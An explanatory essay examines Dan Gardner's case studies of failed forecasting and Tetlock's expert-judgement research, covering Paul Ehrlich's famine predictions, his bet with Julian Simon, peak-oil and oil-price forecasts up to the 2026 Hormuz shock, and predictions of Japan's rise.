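# Dan Gardner's case studies of failed prediction, from Paul Ehrlich to economic forecasters

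## What does Dan Gardner argue, and what can failed predictions prove?

Dan Gardner is a Canadian journalist with degrees in history and law. He was a columnist at the *Ottawa Citizen* when he wrote *Future Babble* (2011; first published in Canada in 2010), a book about failed forecasts. The book bases much of its argument on research by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, with whom Gardner later wrote *Superforecasting* (2015).

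In *Future Babble*, Gardner argues that experts are bad at predicting politics, economics and society because the world is too complicated and the human brain makes systematic mistakes. He says people believe the experts anyway because uncertainty about the future disturbs them and a confident expert relieves that feeling. Journalists contribute by choosing experts who sound sure, because they like simple, dramatic stories. In *Some Thoughts on Gardner's "Future Babble"* (2023), a reviewer at the blog Book and Sword doubts part of this. People in the ancient world tried to foresee wars and marriages, but the reviewer knows of nobody before the twentieth century who claimed to predict prices decades ahead. The modern trade in long-range forecasts may therefore owe more to newspapers and big companies than to human nature. Gardner's account allows for both influences, since he treats the wish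 to know the future as ancient and blames the media for much of what now encourages it.

Gardner's examples of failure include boom forecasts (confident predictions of lasting peace, prosperity or technical marvels) as well as pessimistic ones. In 1902 the American economist John Bates Clark imagined himself looking back from 2002 on a century without war, in which the slums had become happy homes and labour had made peace with capital. Clark thought that nations so closely tied by trade would never break those ties by fighting. The First World War began twelve years after he wrote. Herman Kahn, a founder of the Hudson Institute think tank, made another boom forecast in *The Year 2000*, published in 1967. He thought it "very likely" that by the end of the century people would mine with nuclear explosives, light large areas at night with artificial moons and live in permanent colonies under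 the sea. He also expected the Soviet Union to have one of the world's fastest-growing economies in 2000, but it dissolved in 1991.

Gardner takes an example of a doom forecast, meaning a confident prediction of disaster, from H. G. Wells. In 1946 the novelist wrote that the end of everything we call life was "close at hand and cannot be evaded". Western countries instead had decades of growth and a baby boom, which Gardner points out nobody had predicted.

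### The missing rate of failure

After recounting many failed predictions, Gardner admits that these stories do not prove his point. People dispute whether particular forecasts failed, and the forecasters themselves hardly ever concede it. Even if everyone accepted every example, Gardner would have shown only that some predictions fail, or with enough examples that many do. He would not have shown the failure rate, because a long list of failures is compatible with a high or a low one. He writes that if 99 predictions in 100 fail, people might as well consult fortune cookies, but if one in 100 fails, experts deserve something like reverence.

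Correct predictions are no better as evidence, as Gardner shows with Amory Lovins, an American energy expert. In 1981 Lovins predicted that the Soviet Union would effectively collapse from internal political stress some time between 1995 and 2005. This looks like rare insight only when taken alone, because Lovins made dozens of predictions in the same forecast, and Gardner reports that almost all the others went badly wrong. Lovins expected that by the end of the 1980s nuclear power would survive only in dictatorships, oil and gas would be scarce and hugely expensive, and unreliable food supplies would drive Americans to farm in their cities. Gardner concludes that Lovins was lucky, since someone who makes enough varied predictions will eventually get one right by chance.

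He probably was, but the example can't prove it, because a person can understand Soviet politics and still be bad at predicting oil. Gardner also passes over the fact that the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, more than three years before the start of the period Lovins gave. A strict scorer would count even the bull's eye as a miss, or at best as close.

Checking all of a forecaster's predictions and counting how many came true is still a sound method, but Gardner does not apply it evenly. He checks Lovins's one success against the rest of the forecast, but when he quotes Kahn's prediction of artificial moons, he does not say how the rest of Kahn's book turned out. In *An Unpredicted Outcome of Our Exchange* (Cato Unbound, 2011), a reply to critics, Gardner and Tetlock write that finding examples is very different from keeping systematic score. Gardner's own examples do not meet that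 standard.

People had already made small attempts to check forecasts against outcomes. In 1984 the *Economist* asked sixteen people for ten-year economic forecasts: four former finance ministers, four chairmen of multinational companies, four Oxford economics students and four London dustmen. The dustmen tied with the chairmen for first place, and the ministers came last. Gardner himself says this is little more than a good story, because each group had only four people.

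### Tetlock's experiment

Tetlock began his study in the mid-1980s, after sitting on an American committee of social scientists who hoped to help prevent nuclear war. The liberals and conservatives on it disagreed about where the Soviet Union was heading. When Mikhail Gorbachev came to power and liberalised the country, which neither side had expected, both said events had proved them right. Tetlock wanted a test whose results nobody could explain away. In *Quantifying the Unquantifiable*, the first chapter of his *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he argued that case studies could not provide one, because showing that someone judged badly requires showing what would have happened otherwise, and people tend to answer that question according to their politics. He instead put large numbers of questions to large numbers of experts and scored all the answers by the same rules.

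Tetlock recruited 284 political scientists, economists, journalists and others who commented or advised on public affairs for a living. The questions had to be precise enough that nobody could later argue about the answer. In the basic format, which Collins describes in *Expert Political judgment*, the expert saw three possible outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election, and divided ten points among them according to their likelihood. Gardner puts the total at 27,450 judgements. Marginal Revolution's *Don't trust expert predictions* (2005) gives 82,361, almost exactly three times as many, presumably because it counts each of the three outcomes separately. Tetlock also answered the same questions using mindless rules, such as always predicting no change, to see whether the experts could beat them.

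He scored forecasters on calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely their stated probabilities match results. For example, 70 per cent of the events they call 70 per cent likely should happen. Discrimination is how well they assign high probabilities to events that happen and low probabilities to events that don't.

A forecaster can be good at calibration and poor at discrimination, or the other way round, as an invented example shows. Ann and Ben each judge whether the governments of 100 countries will fall within a year, and 30 of them do. Ann says "30 per cent" every time. Her calibration is perfect, but her discrimination is nil because she gives every government the same chance of falling. Ben says 25 governments are certain to fall and the other 75 are certain to survive. Of the 25, 15 fall (60 per cent), and of the 75, another 15 fall (20 per cent). Ben plainly knows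 something about which governments are in danger, since those he expected to fall did so three times as often as the rest, but his calibration is terrible because he was certain every time and often wrong.

The Brier score combines both qualities in one number. It is the average of the squared differences between each stated probability and the result (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), so a lower score is better. Ben scores 0.25, which is worse than the 0.21 scored by Ann, who knew only the average. If he had said 60 and 20 per cent instead of 100 and 0, he would have scored 0.18 and beaten her.

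Tetlock's experts were much like Ben. Gardner reports that they did worse than random guessing on calibration but somewhat better on discrimination, and that they beat chance "by a whisker" when the two were combined. He calls that margin irrelevant in practice and concludes that the experts' predictions were "no more accurate than random guesses".

That is only slightly too strong as a gloss on the combined score, but it misleads as an account of what experts know. Tetlock and Gardner wrote "only slightly more accurate than random guessing" a little later, in the lead essay of Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* (2011). In *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, Tetlock told Knowledge at Wharton that his main finding was overconfidence, with things the experts called 90 per cent likely happening about 70 per cent of the time. According to a review of *Superforecasting*,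 the events they considered sure things happened about 73 per cent of the time, and those they gave little or no chance happened about 15 per cent of the time. If the experts had sorted events at random, the two rates would have been much the same.

Random guessing also has an advantage in this contest, because when exactly one of three outcomes must happen, anyone who gives each a one-third chance is perfectly calibrated overall without knowing anything. The economist Bryan Caplan made a related complaint in Bet On It's *My Defense of Experts Against the Leading Expert*, arguing that Tetlock made random guessing look much better by dividing the possible answers into sensible categories. In an earlier post, *Tackling Tetlock*, Caplan noted that Tetlock left out questions experts would find dumb, so the results cover contested questions and not those on which a field agrees. Caplan also points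 out that in the one large comparison with laypeople in Tetlock's book, Berkeley psychology undergraduates did far worse than the experts and worse than chance. These points undercut Gardner's joke that people who want forecasts might as well go to a fortune teller, because a fortune teller confidently picks one answer instead of giving three sensible answers equal odds, and the same habit hurt the experts' scores.

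### Foxes, hedgehogs and fame

The experts' accuracy varied widely around the average. Doctorates, experience, access to secret information, political views and optimism made no difference, but how the experts thought did. Tetlock described two types of thinker, hedgehogs and foxes, borrowing the names from an essay by the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. Hedgehogs explain most things by one big idea and are very sure of it. Foxes draw on many sources, doubt their own view and revise it. Only the foxes beat chance. Hedgehogs did worse on long-range questions and, more surprisingly, on questions in their own specialty.

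According to passages of *Superforecasting* quoted in Life Itself's *Notes on Tetlock and Gardner's Superforecasting*, the foxes were ahead on discrimination as well as calibration, so they did not win by keeping to the middle of the scale like Ann.

It is less clear how the foxes compared with the mindless rules, because Gardner has given three different answers. In *Future Babble*, "always predict no change" beats both foxes and hedgehogs. In the 2011 essay, the foxes sometimes beat the rule that extends the recent trend, and in *Superforecasting* they "only barely beat" such rules. The safest reading is that the foxes, the best group in the study, roughly tied with the rules. The hedgehogs lost in all three versions. According to the 2011 essay, formal statistical models did better than the foxes, the hedgehogs or the rules.

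Tetlock also found that the bigger an expert's media profile, the less accurate the predictions. He told Knowledge at Wharton that a guest who is certain fundamentalists will stage a coup in Saudi Arabia within a couple of years makes better television than one who sees forces pulling both ways and thinks no great change is the most likely outcome. This finding is the part of the study most relevant to Gardner's claim about belief, but it shows whom the media choose, not why audiences trust them.

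### What *Superforecasting* changed

By 2015 Tetlock had tired of hearing that experts do no better than a dart-throwing chimpanzee, a joke he had helped to spread. In the opening chapter of *Superforecasting*, he and Gardner clarify that the average expert in Tetlock's research did little better than guessing on many of the questions, but not all. Experts beat chance most easily when they looked one year ahead, and their accuracy fell towards chance at three to five years. The book dismisses the idea that all expert forecasts are useless as "nonsense".

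It also has new evidence from Tetlock's Good Judgment Project, which had thousands of volunteers forecast world events from 2011 to 2015 in a tournament run by an American intelligence research agency. Most of the forecasts covered periods of one month to one year. They beat the official control group's by 60 per cent in the first year and 78 per cent in the second. Tetlock said in a class published by Edge (2015) that the best volunteers could forecast about as well 400 days ahead as ordinary ones could 80 days ahead. In *Can We Improve Predictions?*, Horgan asked Tetlock whether he took back anything in his first book, and Tetlock could think of nothing. He said that the questions in the new tournament covered shorter periods, and that the forecasters could update their answers and wanted public credit for them.

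Gardner's sentence about random guesses therefore needs a time limit, which he did not give. This weakens his historical cases less than one might expect, because they involve long-range forecasts. Clark looked a century ahead and Kahn a third of a century, and Tetlock still said in the Edge class that hardly anyone does appreciably better than the chimp when forecasting five years ahead.

Gardner's argument is weaker when he applies the study's findings to named people. Tetlock promised his experts anonymity, so readers cannot look up how any famous forecaster scored, or whether that person took part. Gardner nevertheless writes flatly, on his own judgement, that Paul Ehrlich, the Stanford biologist who predicted mass famine for the 1970s, "is a hedgehog", and that many of the other failed forecasters in his book are too. By his account, Tetlock's experts answered questions about their thinking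 style at the start, before anyone could know how their forecasts would turn out. Gardner classifies authors afterwards, from books whose predictions he already believes failed, and it is easy to describe a failed forecaster as someone with one big idea. The label may well fit Ehrlich, but it cannot do much to explain why he was wrong if Gardner applied it partly because he was wrong. Explaining the error requires looking at what Ehrlich wrote and what then happened to the world's food supply.

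## What did Paul Ehrlich predict, and what did his bet with Julian Simon settle?

When *The Population Bomb* came out in May 1968, Paul Ehrlich was a Stanford entomologist known among biologists for his work on butterflies. He and his wife Anne wrote it in three weeks of evenings, but the publisher wanted a single author and put only his name on the cover. According to Smithsonian magazine's *The Book That Incited a Worldwide Fear of Overpopulation*, few people noticed the paperback at first. It eventually sold 3 million copies, and by Stanford Magazine's count Ehrlich appeared on Johnny Carson's *Tonight Show* about 20 times.

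The book begins, "The battle to feed all of humanity is over." Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s despite any emergency programmes started at the time, and that nothing could prevent a substantial rise in the world's death rate. Later editions allowed more time. According to Cambridge Blog (2017), they moved the famines to the 1980s, while the opening quoted in The Fulcrum's *Paul Ehrlich was wrong about everything* has "the 1970s and 1980s".

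Ehrlich reasoned that populations in poor countries were growing faster than their farmers could increase food production. He believed no programme could close the gap in time to prevent mass death. He wrote that India "couldn't possibly feed two hundred million more people by 1980", and in 1967 he had called for an end to emergency food aid there because he considered the case hopeless. His argument depended on how fast farmers could raise their output, but Ehrlich was a butterfly specialist and had no special knowledge of that subject.

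People who did have that knowledge often agreed with him. In 1967 William Paddock, an agronomist, and his brother Paul, a foreign service officer, published *Famine 1975!* The biologist James Bonner, reviewing it in *Science*, wrote that "all serious students of the plight of the underdeveloped nations" thought famine was inevitable there. Only the date was in doubt, with the US Department of Agriculture expecting famine to begin in 1985 and Bonner guessing some time between 1977 and 1985.

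Gardner quotes this review to show that whole professions can be wrong together. The review shows that the forecast was respectable, but it is weaker evidence that everyone agreed, because Bonner counted only "serious" and "responsible" people and so could ignore anyone who disagreed. Wide agreement would also weaken Gardner's own explanation of the error. If most specialists expected famine, many cautious foxes must have expected it too, so calling Ehrlich a hedgehog can explain at most why he was so certain and so welcome on television.

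### What happened to the food supply

Between 1961 and 2000 the world's population doubled and, by Gardner's figures, the calories eaten per person rose by 24 per cent, so people ate about two and a half times as much food in total. The rise per person was 20 per cent in India and 73 per cent in China. The Chinese figure overstates the trend because it starts from the end of a famine that killed some 30 million people between 1959 and 1961.

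The death rate is a clearer test than famine because it doesn't require deciding what counts as a famine. It fell from 17 per 1,000 people in 1960 to seven in 2019, according to the Washington Examiner's *The dark legacy of Paul Ehrlich’s Population Bomb*.

Most of the extra food came from the Green Revolution, the large rise in crop yields from new seed varieties, fertiliser and irrigation. It was well under way when Ehrlich wrote: the American plant breeder Norman Borlaug had spent years developing wheat in Mexico, and he won the Nobel Peace Prize before the 1971 edition of *The Population Bomb* appeared. India was self-sufficient in grain by 1974, James Schneider notes at Econlib. Its population meanwhile grew from 548 million in 1971 to 683 million in 1981, according to the Breakthrough Institute's *Paul Ehrlich Was Wrong About India*.

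Some optimists were right for the wrong reason. In 1966 *Time* assured readers that the predicted starvation would not come. It based this on experts at the RAND Corporation, who foresaw frogmen living in underwater bunkhouses and farming seaweed, which chemists might one day make taste like steak or bourbon.

The 1970s did have famines. Early in the decade, drought helped cause famines in Ethiopia and the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara. The historian Cormac Ó Gráda estimated that the 1972–73 drought in India killed about 100,000 people. Bangladesh had a famine in 1974, and Cambodians starved under the Khmer Rouge later in the decade.

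Even high estimates put the decade's famine deaths at a few million, a small fraction of the hundreds of millions Ehrlich expected. Most of these famines also had causes other than too many people for the available food. The economist Amartya Sen found that Bangladesh had more food per head in 1974 than in the years just before and after, but many labourers could not afford it. Ó Gráda attributes the Cambodian famine to "human agency". The droughts come closest to what Ehrlich had in mind, but a failed harvest causes a temporary shortage, and he had predicted a permanent one.

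Schneider, at Econlib, counts six famines on Ó Gráda's list that each killed more than a million people in the 50 years before *The Population Bomb* came out in 1968, and none since. War or government policy helped cause five of the six, so population pressure was a poor predictor of mass starvation even before 1968.

The United Nations estimated that about 673 million people, some 8 per cent of humanity, were still hungry in 2024. That figure does not measure the deaths from starvation that Ehrlich had predicted.

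It is hard to defend the book as a self-negating prophecy, one that failed because people acted on it. Borlaug's work came first, and attempts to limit births were not what spared India the predicted famine. In 1976 and 1977 the Indian government sterilised more than 8 million people, and some officials made the operation a condition for irrigation water, ration cards or medical care. The population still grew by about a quarter over the decade. In *Paul Ehrlich was wrong about everything*, Jerusalem Demsas (2026) criticises Ehrlich, who had advocated compulsion where voluntary methods failed, over the campaign. It is hard to say how much his book contributed to the campaign, but the campaign shows the harm that acting on such a forecast could do.

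### Wrong, or only early?

Ehrlich conceded some of this in a 2009 essay with Anne Ehrlich. They wrote that the book had "underestimated the impact of the Green Revolution", so fewer people starved than they had expected. They still thought its analysis was sound, and said its "most serious flaw" was that it was "much too optimistic about the future". They believed a vast catastrophe was becoming steadily more likely. In a 2004 interview, Ehrlich said he felt "little embarrassment" and pointed to 600 million people who were very hungry. In 2015, when an interviewer raised the failed dates, he replied that "timing to an ecologist is very very different than timing to an average person".

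A forecaster can misjudge a date and still be right about a danger, but Ehrlich's remark about ecologists is a bad defence because he gave his dates in a paperback for average people. Caplan, who quoted the interview at Econlib (2015), objected that if this excuse were allowed, nobody could ever be wrong.

Much of Ehrlich's argument also depended on his dates. He said famine would come in spite of any crash programme, which made sense only if it was too close to prevent. If the danger was 50 or 100 years away, there was time to breed better wheat and no case for giving up on India.

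Gardner answers that Ehrlich treats the failure of the prediction as a minor matter of timing. Later in *Future Babble* he also accuses Ehrlich of a double standard, for claiming credit for foreseeing AIDS and global warming while disowning the scenarios that failed. Ehrlich had expected epidemics among crowded people weakened by hunger, which is not how AIDS arose. But Gardner concedes that the absence of famine in the 1970s does not prove that population growth will never cause one, and that reasonable people can disagree about whether the forecast failed. The second concession is too generous, because although people can reasonably disagree about the long-term danger, Ehrlich's book gave a decade and a death toll, and both were wrong.

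The argument revived when Ehrlich died on 13 March 2026, aged 93. The *New York Times* said in the subheading of its obituary that his predictions had "proved premature". The columnist Jonah Goldberg took the word as a sign that Ehrlich's thesis still had a strong grip on elite opinion, and the Washington Examiner columnist called the description false. In November the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published a tribute that mentioned critics of his "failed predictions", and Demsas objected to the quotation marks.

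Calling Ehrlich's famine predictions "premature" is itself a forecast, since it implies that the famines are still coming. The word also obscures the fact that he misjudged the timing more than once. In 1990 he told Ronald Bailey, a journalist at *Reason* magazine, that the population collapse would come between 2000 and 2010, and it didn't happen then either.

### How the bet worked

The economist Julian Simon at first agreed with Ehrlich. In 1969 he calculated that a poor country gained $114 from each birth it avoided, while preventing one by handing out contraceptives cost only $5. He changed his mind after reading research that found no strong link between lower fertility and economic growth. He came to think that scarcity leads people to look for new supplies, substitutes and ways to use less, and that their work eventually makes resources cheaper than before.

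Ehrlich had once said he would take even money that England would not exist in 2000. Simon offered to accept that bet or, more realistically, to stake $10,000 that raw materials would not become more expensive in the long run. Ehrlich could choose the materials and any date more than a year away.

With his colleagues John Harte and John Holdren, Ehrlich chose copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten. On paper, they bought $200 worth of each at the prices of 29 September 1980, for a total of $1,000. Ten years later, the two sides would price the same quantities again and adjust for inflation. If the total had risen, Simon would pay the difference, and if it had fallen, Ehrlich would. Simon took the larger risk, because a price can rise without limit but can't fall below zero.

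By September 1990 the world had over 800 million more people, and all five metals were cheaper after adjusting for inflation. Ehrlich posted Simon a cheque for $576.07 with no note.

The usual explanation of the sum is that the basket's value fell from $1,000 to $423.93 in 1980 money. Reason's *Betting on Humanity's Future*, Bailey's review of Paul Sabin's history of the bet, reports a fall of more than 50 per cent. The metals' prices don't fit this explanation. American consumer prices rose by about 58 per cent over the decade, and adjusting for that rise gives the following results for two of the metals.

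| Metal | Price per pound, 1980 | Amount bought for $200 | Price per pound, 1990 | Value in 1990 | Value in 1980 money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chromium | $3.90 | 51.3 lb | $3.70 | $190 | $120 |
| Tin | $8.72 | 22.9 lb | $3.88 | $89 | $56 |

Before adjusting for inflation, copper and nickel cost more in 1990 than in 1980, so a $200 lot of either was still worth at least $126 in 1980 money. The four metals other than tungsten were together worth at least $428, which is more than $423.93. Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2010), however, write in *Luck or skill?* that all five metals had fallen in price even before the inflation adjustment.

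The cheque makes sense if the two sides calculated it in 1990 dollars. The original $1,000 was equivalent to about $1,580 by then. If the metals were worth just over $1,000, the difference is $576. In that case, the metals cost about the same as they had ten years earlier before adjusting for inflation, and a little over a third less after adjusting for it. Simon won comfortably either way, but probably by less than is usually reported.

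### Would Ehrlich have won in another decade?

Kiel and colleagues conclude that Simon was lucky. They reran the bet for every ten-year period between 1900 and 2008, using the same five metals in equal dollar amounts. Ehrlich would have won 61 of the 99 bets, with an average gain of 12.8 per cent. He would also have won about 60 per cent of bets lasting 25 years. The decade of the real bet was among the 15 worst for him, and the best was 1998 to 2008.

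Simon was lucky, but the study does not show that Ehrlich was right about the trend. Most of the 99 periods overlap, so a single boom appears in many of them, and the data end in 2008, after a steep rise in commodity prices. Kiel and colleagues cite an earlier calculation by McClintick and Emmett that used ten separate decades of the twentieth century. Simon would have won in five of those decades, and he would also have won a bet over the whole century.

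The average gain can mislead too. Suppose a metal's price halves in one decade and doubles in the next. The price is back where it started, but the average of a 50 per cent loss and a 100 per cent gain is a 25 per cent gain.

A 2002 International Monetary Fund study, cited by Reason, found that real commodity prices had fallen by about 1 per cent a year over 140 years. At that rate, prices drop by roughly 10 per cent in a decade. Booms and slumps can easily move metal prices by several times as much, so the result of a ten-year bet depends mostly on where in the cycle it begins and ends. The long-term trend favoured Simon, but it can account for only a small part of his winnings.

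The bet did even less to settle the argument about famine. The price of tungsten could have doubled without anyone going hungry, so Ehrlich could have won the bet and still been wrong about famine in the 1970s. He said afterwards that he and his colleagues had always thought renewable resources were a better measure of the planet's condition. That is a fair objection to using metals, but Ehrlich had chosen them himself.

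### The bet Simon refused

Simon wanted another bet, and in 1995 Ehrlich and the climatologist Stephen Schneider offered him 15 bets at $1,000 each. They predicted, among other things, that by 2004 the world would be warmer than ten years earlier, with more carbon dioxide in the air, less cropland and firewood per person, fewer species and more deaths from AIDS. Simon turned them down. He wanted to bet on measures of human welfare, such as life expectancy and food prices, and he compared their offer to answering a bet on how Olympic athletes would perform with a bet on the condition of the track.

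In *Care to Wager Again?* (2021), which Caplan quotes in *Truth Serum*, Desrochers, Geloso and Szurmak calculated that Ehrlich and Schneider would have won eleven of the bets and Simon one, with three too uncertain to call. Replacing the 2004 figures with the most recent data changes the count to nine to three. AIDS deaths, for example, rose as predicted but later fell sharply.

Simon had reason to refuse several of the 15 bets, because he could have lost them even if he was right that people's lives were improving. Rich people burn hardly any firewood, so a fall in firewood per person may mean that families have bought stoves. A growing population has less cropland per person almost by definition, and this harms nobody if yields rise enough to make up for it. Warming and the loss of species, however, can do real damage that Simon's preferred measures would show late or not at all.

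Simon did well on those measures. Life expectancy rose from 66.1 years in 1994 to 68.7 in 2004, and people ate more calories and more fish, counting farmed fish. Of the indicators he had suggested, only skin cancer went against him.

Desrochers and colleagues conclude that events "largely validated" Simon's optimism. The welfare figures support that conclusion, but their extension of the deadline deserves little weight. Ehrlich and Schneider would have won the ten-year bet they offered, and extending it for Simon is inconsistent with refusing to let Ehrlich move his predicted famines to a later decade.

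### Did Simon come to resemble Ehrlich?

Gardner's criticism extends to Simon. According to Book and Sword's summary of *Future Babble*, he argues that celebrity debunkers such as Simon can come to resemble their rivals. They have to insist that the claims they attack are important, and they need the same showmanship to get into the news. Sabin also blames both men, according to SEJ, for an all-or-nothing contest that reduced the issues to "stark and divisive terms". Bailey accepts in Reason that both overstated their case, but objects to blaming them equally because Simon's predictions were mostly right and Ehrlich's mostly wrong.

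Gardner's comparison fits the two men's public manner, since Simon courted publicity with his challenges and also explained a great deal by one big idea. It fits their treatment of evidence less well, because Simon had reversed his view of population growth after reading research that contradicted it. Simon also lost a $1,000 bet, made in 1996 with the forestry professor David South, that the real price of timber would fall over five years. Prices rose, and Simon paid in 1997, four years early.

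## What happened to the forecasts about oil, Japan and the economy?

Ehrlich left oil out of his bet with Simon, although it was the raw material whose scarcity most worried Western governments at the time. In 1977 President Jimmy Carter had called for the "moral equivalent of war" to shift the American economy off oil. According to Gardner, Carter expected that production would soon fall behind demand and prices would then soar and never come down, and most experts agreed. About eight years later the price collapsed and stayed low for two decades.

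Carter has a better excuse than Ehrlich, because he was urging people to change course and did not tell them it was too late. His warning may have helped prevent what it predicted. But high prices probably did more than the speech, by leading drivers to buy smaller cars and companies to develop new oilfields, as Simon would have expected. A forecast that prices will never come down leaves out this response.

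### Why oil was supposed to peak

Peak oil is the point at which world oil production stops growing and begins to decline. The idea owes most to M. King Hubbert, a geologist at Shell. Output from an oil region rises while companies drill the big, easy fields, and falls as those fields empty and new discoveries get smaller. Hubbert drew this as a symmetrical bell-shaped curve. The area under the curve is all the oil the region will ever produce, so production peaks when half of that oil has been extracted.

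In 1956 Hubbert predicted that American oil output would peak in the late 1960s, and in 1969 he moved the date to the early 1970s. Output peaked in 1970 and fell for most of the next four decades, which made his name. The energy scholar Vaclav Smil, in IEEE Spectrum's *Peak Oil, a Specimen Case of Apocalypic Thinking*, points out that Hubbert was much less accurate about quantities. Output was nearly 20 per cent higher than he had predicted in 1970, and 2.3 times the level on his curve by 2000. He also predicted that world output would peak in 1990 or 2000, but it did not. The geologist Kenneth Deffeyes later predicted a world peak on Thanksgiving Day 2005, but the world produced nearly 14 per cent more crude oil in 2018 than in 2005.

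The amount of oil people can recover depends on the price and on their technique, and the forecasters' mistake was to treat it as fixed. Geologists had long known that some dense rocks held oil that would not flow into an ordinary well. American companies learned to drill sideways along the layer of rock and crack it by pumping in fluid at high pressure. These methods, horizontal drilling and hydraulic fracturing, made the United States the world's largest producer again. Its output reached a record 13.7 million barrels a day in 2025, according to the US Energy Information Administration's *United States on track for record crude oil production in 2026* (2026).

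### Jeff Rubin's forecasts

Gardner's most detailed case study on oil is about Jeff Rubin, who was chief economist at the Canadian investment bank CIBC World Markets. Around 2000, when most experts expected oil to stay cheap, Rubin decided that peak oil was near and that the price would soar. The price began to climb in 2003 and passed $140 a barrel in the first half of 2008.

In "The Age of Scarcity", an April 2008 report, Rubin predicted that oil would cost $130 a barrel in 2009, $150 in 2010, $190 in 2011 and $225 in 2012. He also expected the American and Canadian economies to grow steadily through 2009. In June he raised his forecast to more than $200 by 2010. When the price slipped that summer, he told reporters it was a minor correction. The financial crisis followed, and by the end of the year oil cost just over $30.

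Many others were also wrong about oil prices. *To understand the future of oil, ask the right question*, an extract from Gardner's *Future Babble* in City AM, quotes the investment banker Matthew Simmons on the oil price in July 2008, when it stood at $147 a barrel, "It's not going to collapse." The publisher Steve Forbes had been wrong in the other direction in 2005, when he predicted that the price would fall to between $35 and $40 within a year. It kept rising.

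By November 2008 Rubin was arguing that expensive oil had caused the recession, which had then cut demand for oil and brought the price down. He built a bestselling book on this theory. In *Beware The Rock Star Business Guru*, Gardner reports that he could find no record of Rubin saying this before the crash. Rubin's April report had instead forecast that both economies would keep growing while the price of oil climbed. By Gardner's account, Rubin's book presented him as having seen the crash coming. Gardner thinks Rubin is an almost perfect example of the famous, confident expert whom Tetlock found to be less accurate than others.

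Gardner wrote that column at the end of 2010, when Rubin was predicting triple-digit prices for 2011, and Gardner declined to say whether they would come. The prediction more or less came true. Brent crude, the main international benchmark, averaged about $111 a barrel in both 2011 and 2012, although the main American price averaged about $95. Rubin had therefore been right twice about the direction of prices, which readers would not expect from Gardner's phrase "utterly wrong". But he was wrong about the level, because Brent in 2012 cost about half the $225 he had predicted. His theory of recessions was no more accurate, since Brent stayed above $100 for most of the next two years as well and the American economy kept growing.

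### The oil shock of 2026

The pessimists' best evidence is the oil shock of 2026. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran at the end of February, and the fighting disrupted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, the main route for oil out of the Persian Gulf. The World Bank's *Strait of Hormuz disruption sends oil prices surging* calls the result the largest oil market shock in history. The EIA's *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2026) estimates that producers in the region had to leave 10.9 million barrels a day in the ground in May.

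Many analysts warned at the start of the war that Brent could reach $150 to $200 if Iran disrupted the strait, according to International Business Times' *Analysts Predicted $200 Oil When the U.S. Went to War With Iran* (2026). Iran did disrupt it, but Brent futures peaked at $118.35, on 31 March. Oil for immediate delivery went higher, reaching $131 on 15 September after attacks on a Saudi pipeline that bypassed the strait. By 26 November futures were at $96.57, according to Morningstar's *Front Month ICE Brent Crude Rose 2.07% to Settle at $96.57* (2026), up from about $60 in early January. The record is still $146.08, set in July 2008, or roughly $220 in today's money.

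Hubbert and Rubin expected a shortage because they thought the oil in the ground was running low, but the severe shortage of 2026 happened because a war kept oil from reaching customers. World supply rose by 5.3 million barrels a day between August and October, to 105.4 million, according to Xinhua's *Global oil market expected to return to surplus in Q4* (2026). It could not have recovered that quickly if the fields had been exhausted. Supply was still 2.9 million barrels a day lower than a year earlier, and in November the International Energy Agency called the conflict the biggest threat to energy security in history, as reported in Euronews' *Iran conflict sparks historic energy security threat, IEA warns* (2026).

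Gardner says that no one really knows where the oil price is going. One forecast from 2026 is slight evidence against him. In March the economist Robin Brooks took academic estimates of how far people cut their oil use when the price rises, and calculated the price that would bring demand down to the reduced supply. Brooks (2026) recalls in *Denouement to the Latest Oil Price Scare* that he arrived at a peak of about $125. That was close to the actual peak, but the forecast looked only a few months ahead and took the closure of the strait as given. Longer-range forecasts remain harder. Between September and October the EIA raised its forecast for the average price in 2027 from $74 to $84, which is a large change for one month.

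### Attali and the rise of Japan

In 1990 Jacques Attali, a banker who had advised the French president François Mitterrand, published *Millennium*, a book about the world after 2000. He predicted that Japan and Europe would slowly replace the United States and the Soviet Union as superpowers. China and India would try to stay outside both powers' spheres of influence, but would find this hard because they were desperately poor. Gardner says this was standard thinking among strategists at the time, and that almost nothing Attali predicted came true.

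The Soviet Union did lose its position, but Attali had expected a slow decline and it dissolved within two years. He also deserves credit for saying in advance what would prove him wrong, which most of Gardner's forecasters never did. If China and India joined the world economy, he wrote, "all strategic assumptions underpinning my prognostications would be overturned". He called that a "miracle" and thought it very unlikely. But China had been opening its economy since the late 1970s, so Attali, like Ehrlich with the Green Revolution, was dismissing something already under way.

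Japan looked like a future leader because its economy had grown faster than America's for decades. Extending such a trend in a straight line is a common and often fatal error, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Predicting Economic Booms in Japan and China*, which summarizes an essay on three late-1980s books about Japan. Suppose one economy is 60 per cent as large as another and grows by 4 per cent a year, while the larger one grows by 2 per cent. At those rates, the smaller economy will catch up in a little over 26 years. But if its growth drops to 1 per cent after five years, it will be only 54 per cent as large as the larger one by year 26.

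Such a drop was always likely. A country that is behind can grow quickly by adopting machines and methods that others have developed, but by the 1980s Japan was rich and had less left to copy. A bubble in land and share prices then burst at the start of the 1990s, and a few years later the working-age population began to shrink.

In the mid-1990s, when the yen was very strong, Japan's economy was about 70 per cent as large as America's in dollar terms. It is now roughly a seventh as large. Japan still ranks fourth in the world, having lost third place to Germany in 2023. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) expects it to fall to sixth in 2027. These are the IMF's figures, as given in a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *IMF：日本GDP明年或被印度和英国超越，降至全球第六* (2026):

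| Country | GDP in 2026 (trillion dollars) | GDP in 2027 (trillion dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 4.34 | 4.47 |
| United Kingdom | 4.27 | 4.49 |
| India | 4.06 | 4.52 |

The weak yen exaggerates the decline, because it shrinks Japan's output when economists convert it into dollars. News On Japan's *Japan's GDP Ranking Slips to 6th Behind India and UK* attributes the decline to both the weak yen and slow growth. The predicted ranking also depends on the exchange rate, and a rise of less than 2 per cent in the yen would be enough to keep Japan fourth. Earlier forecasts had India passing Japan in 2025, which did not happen, and Britain passing it only in 2029.

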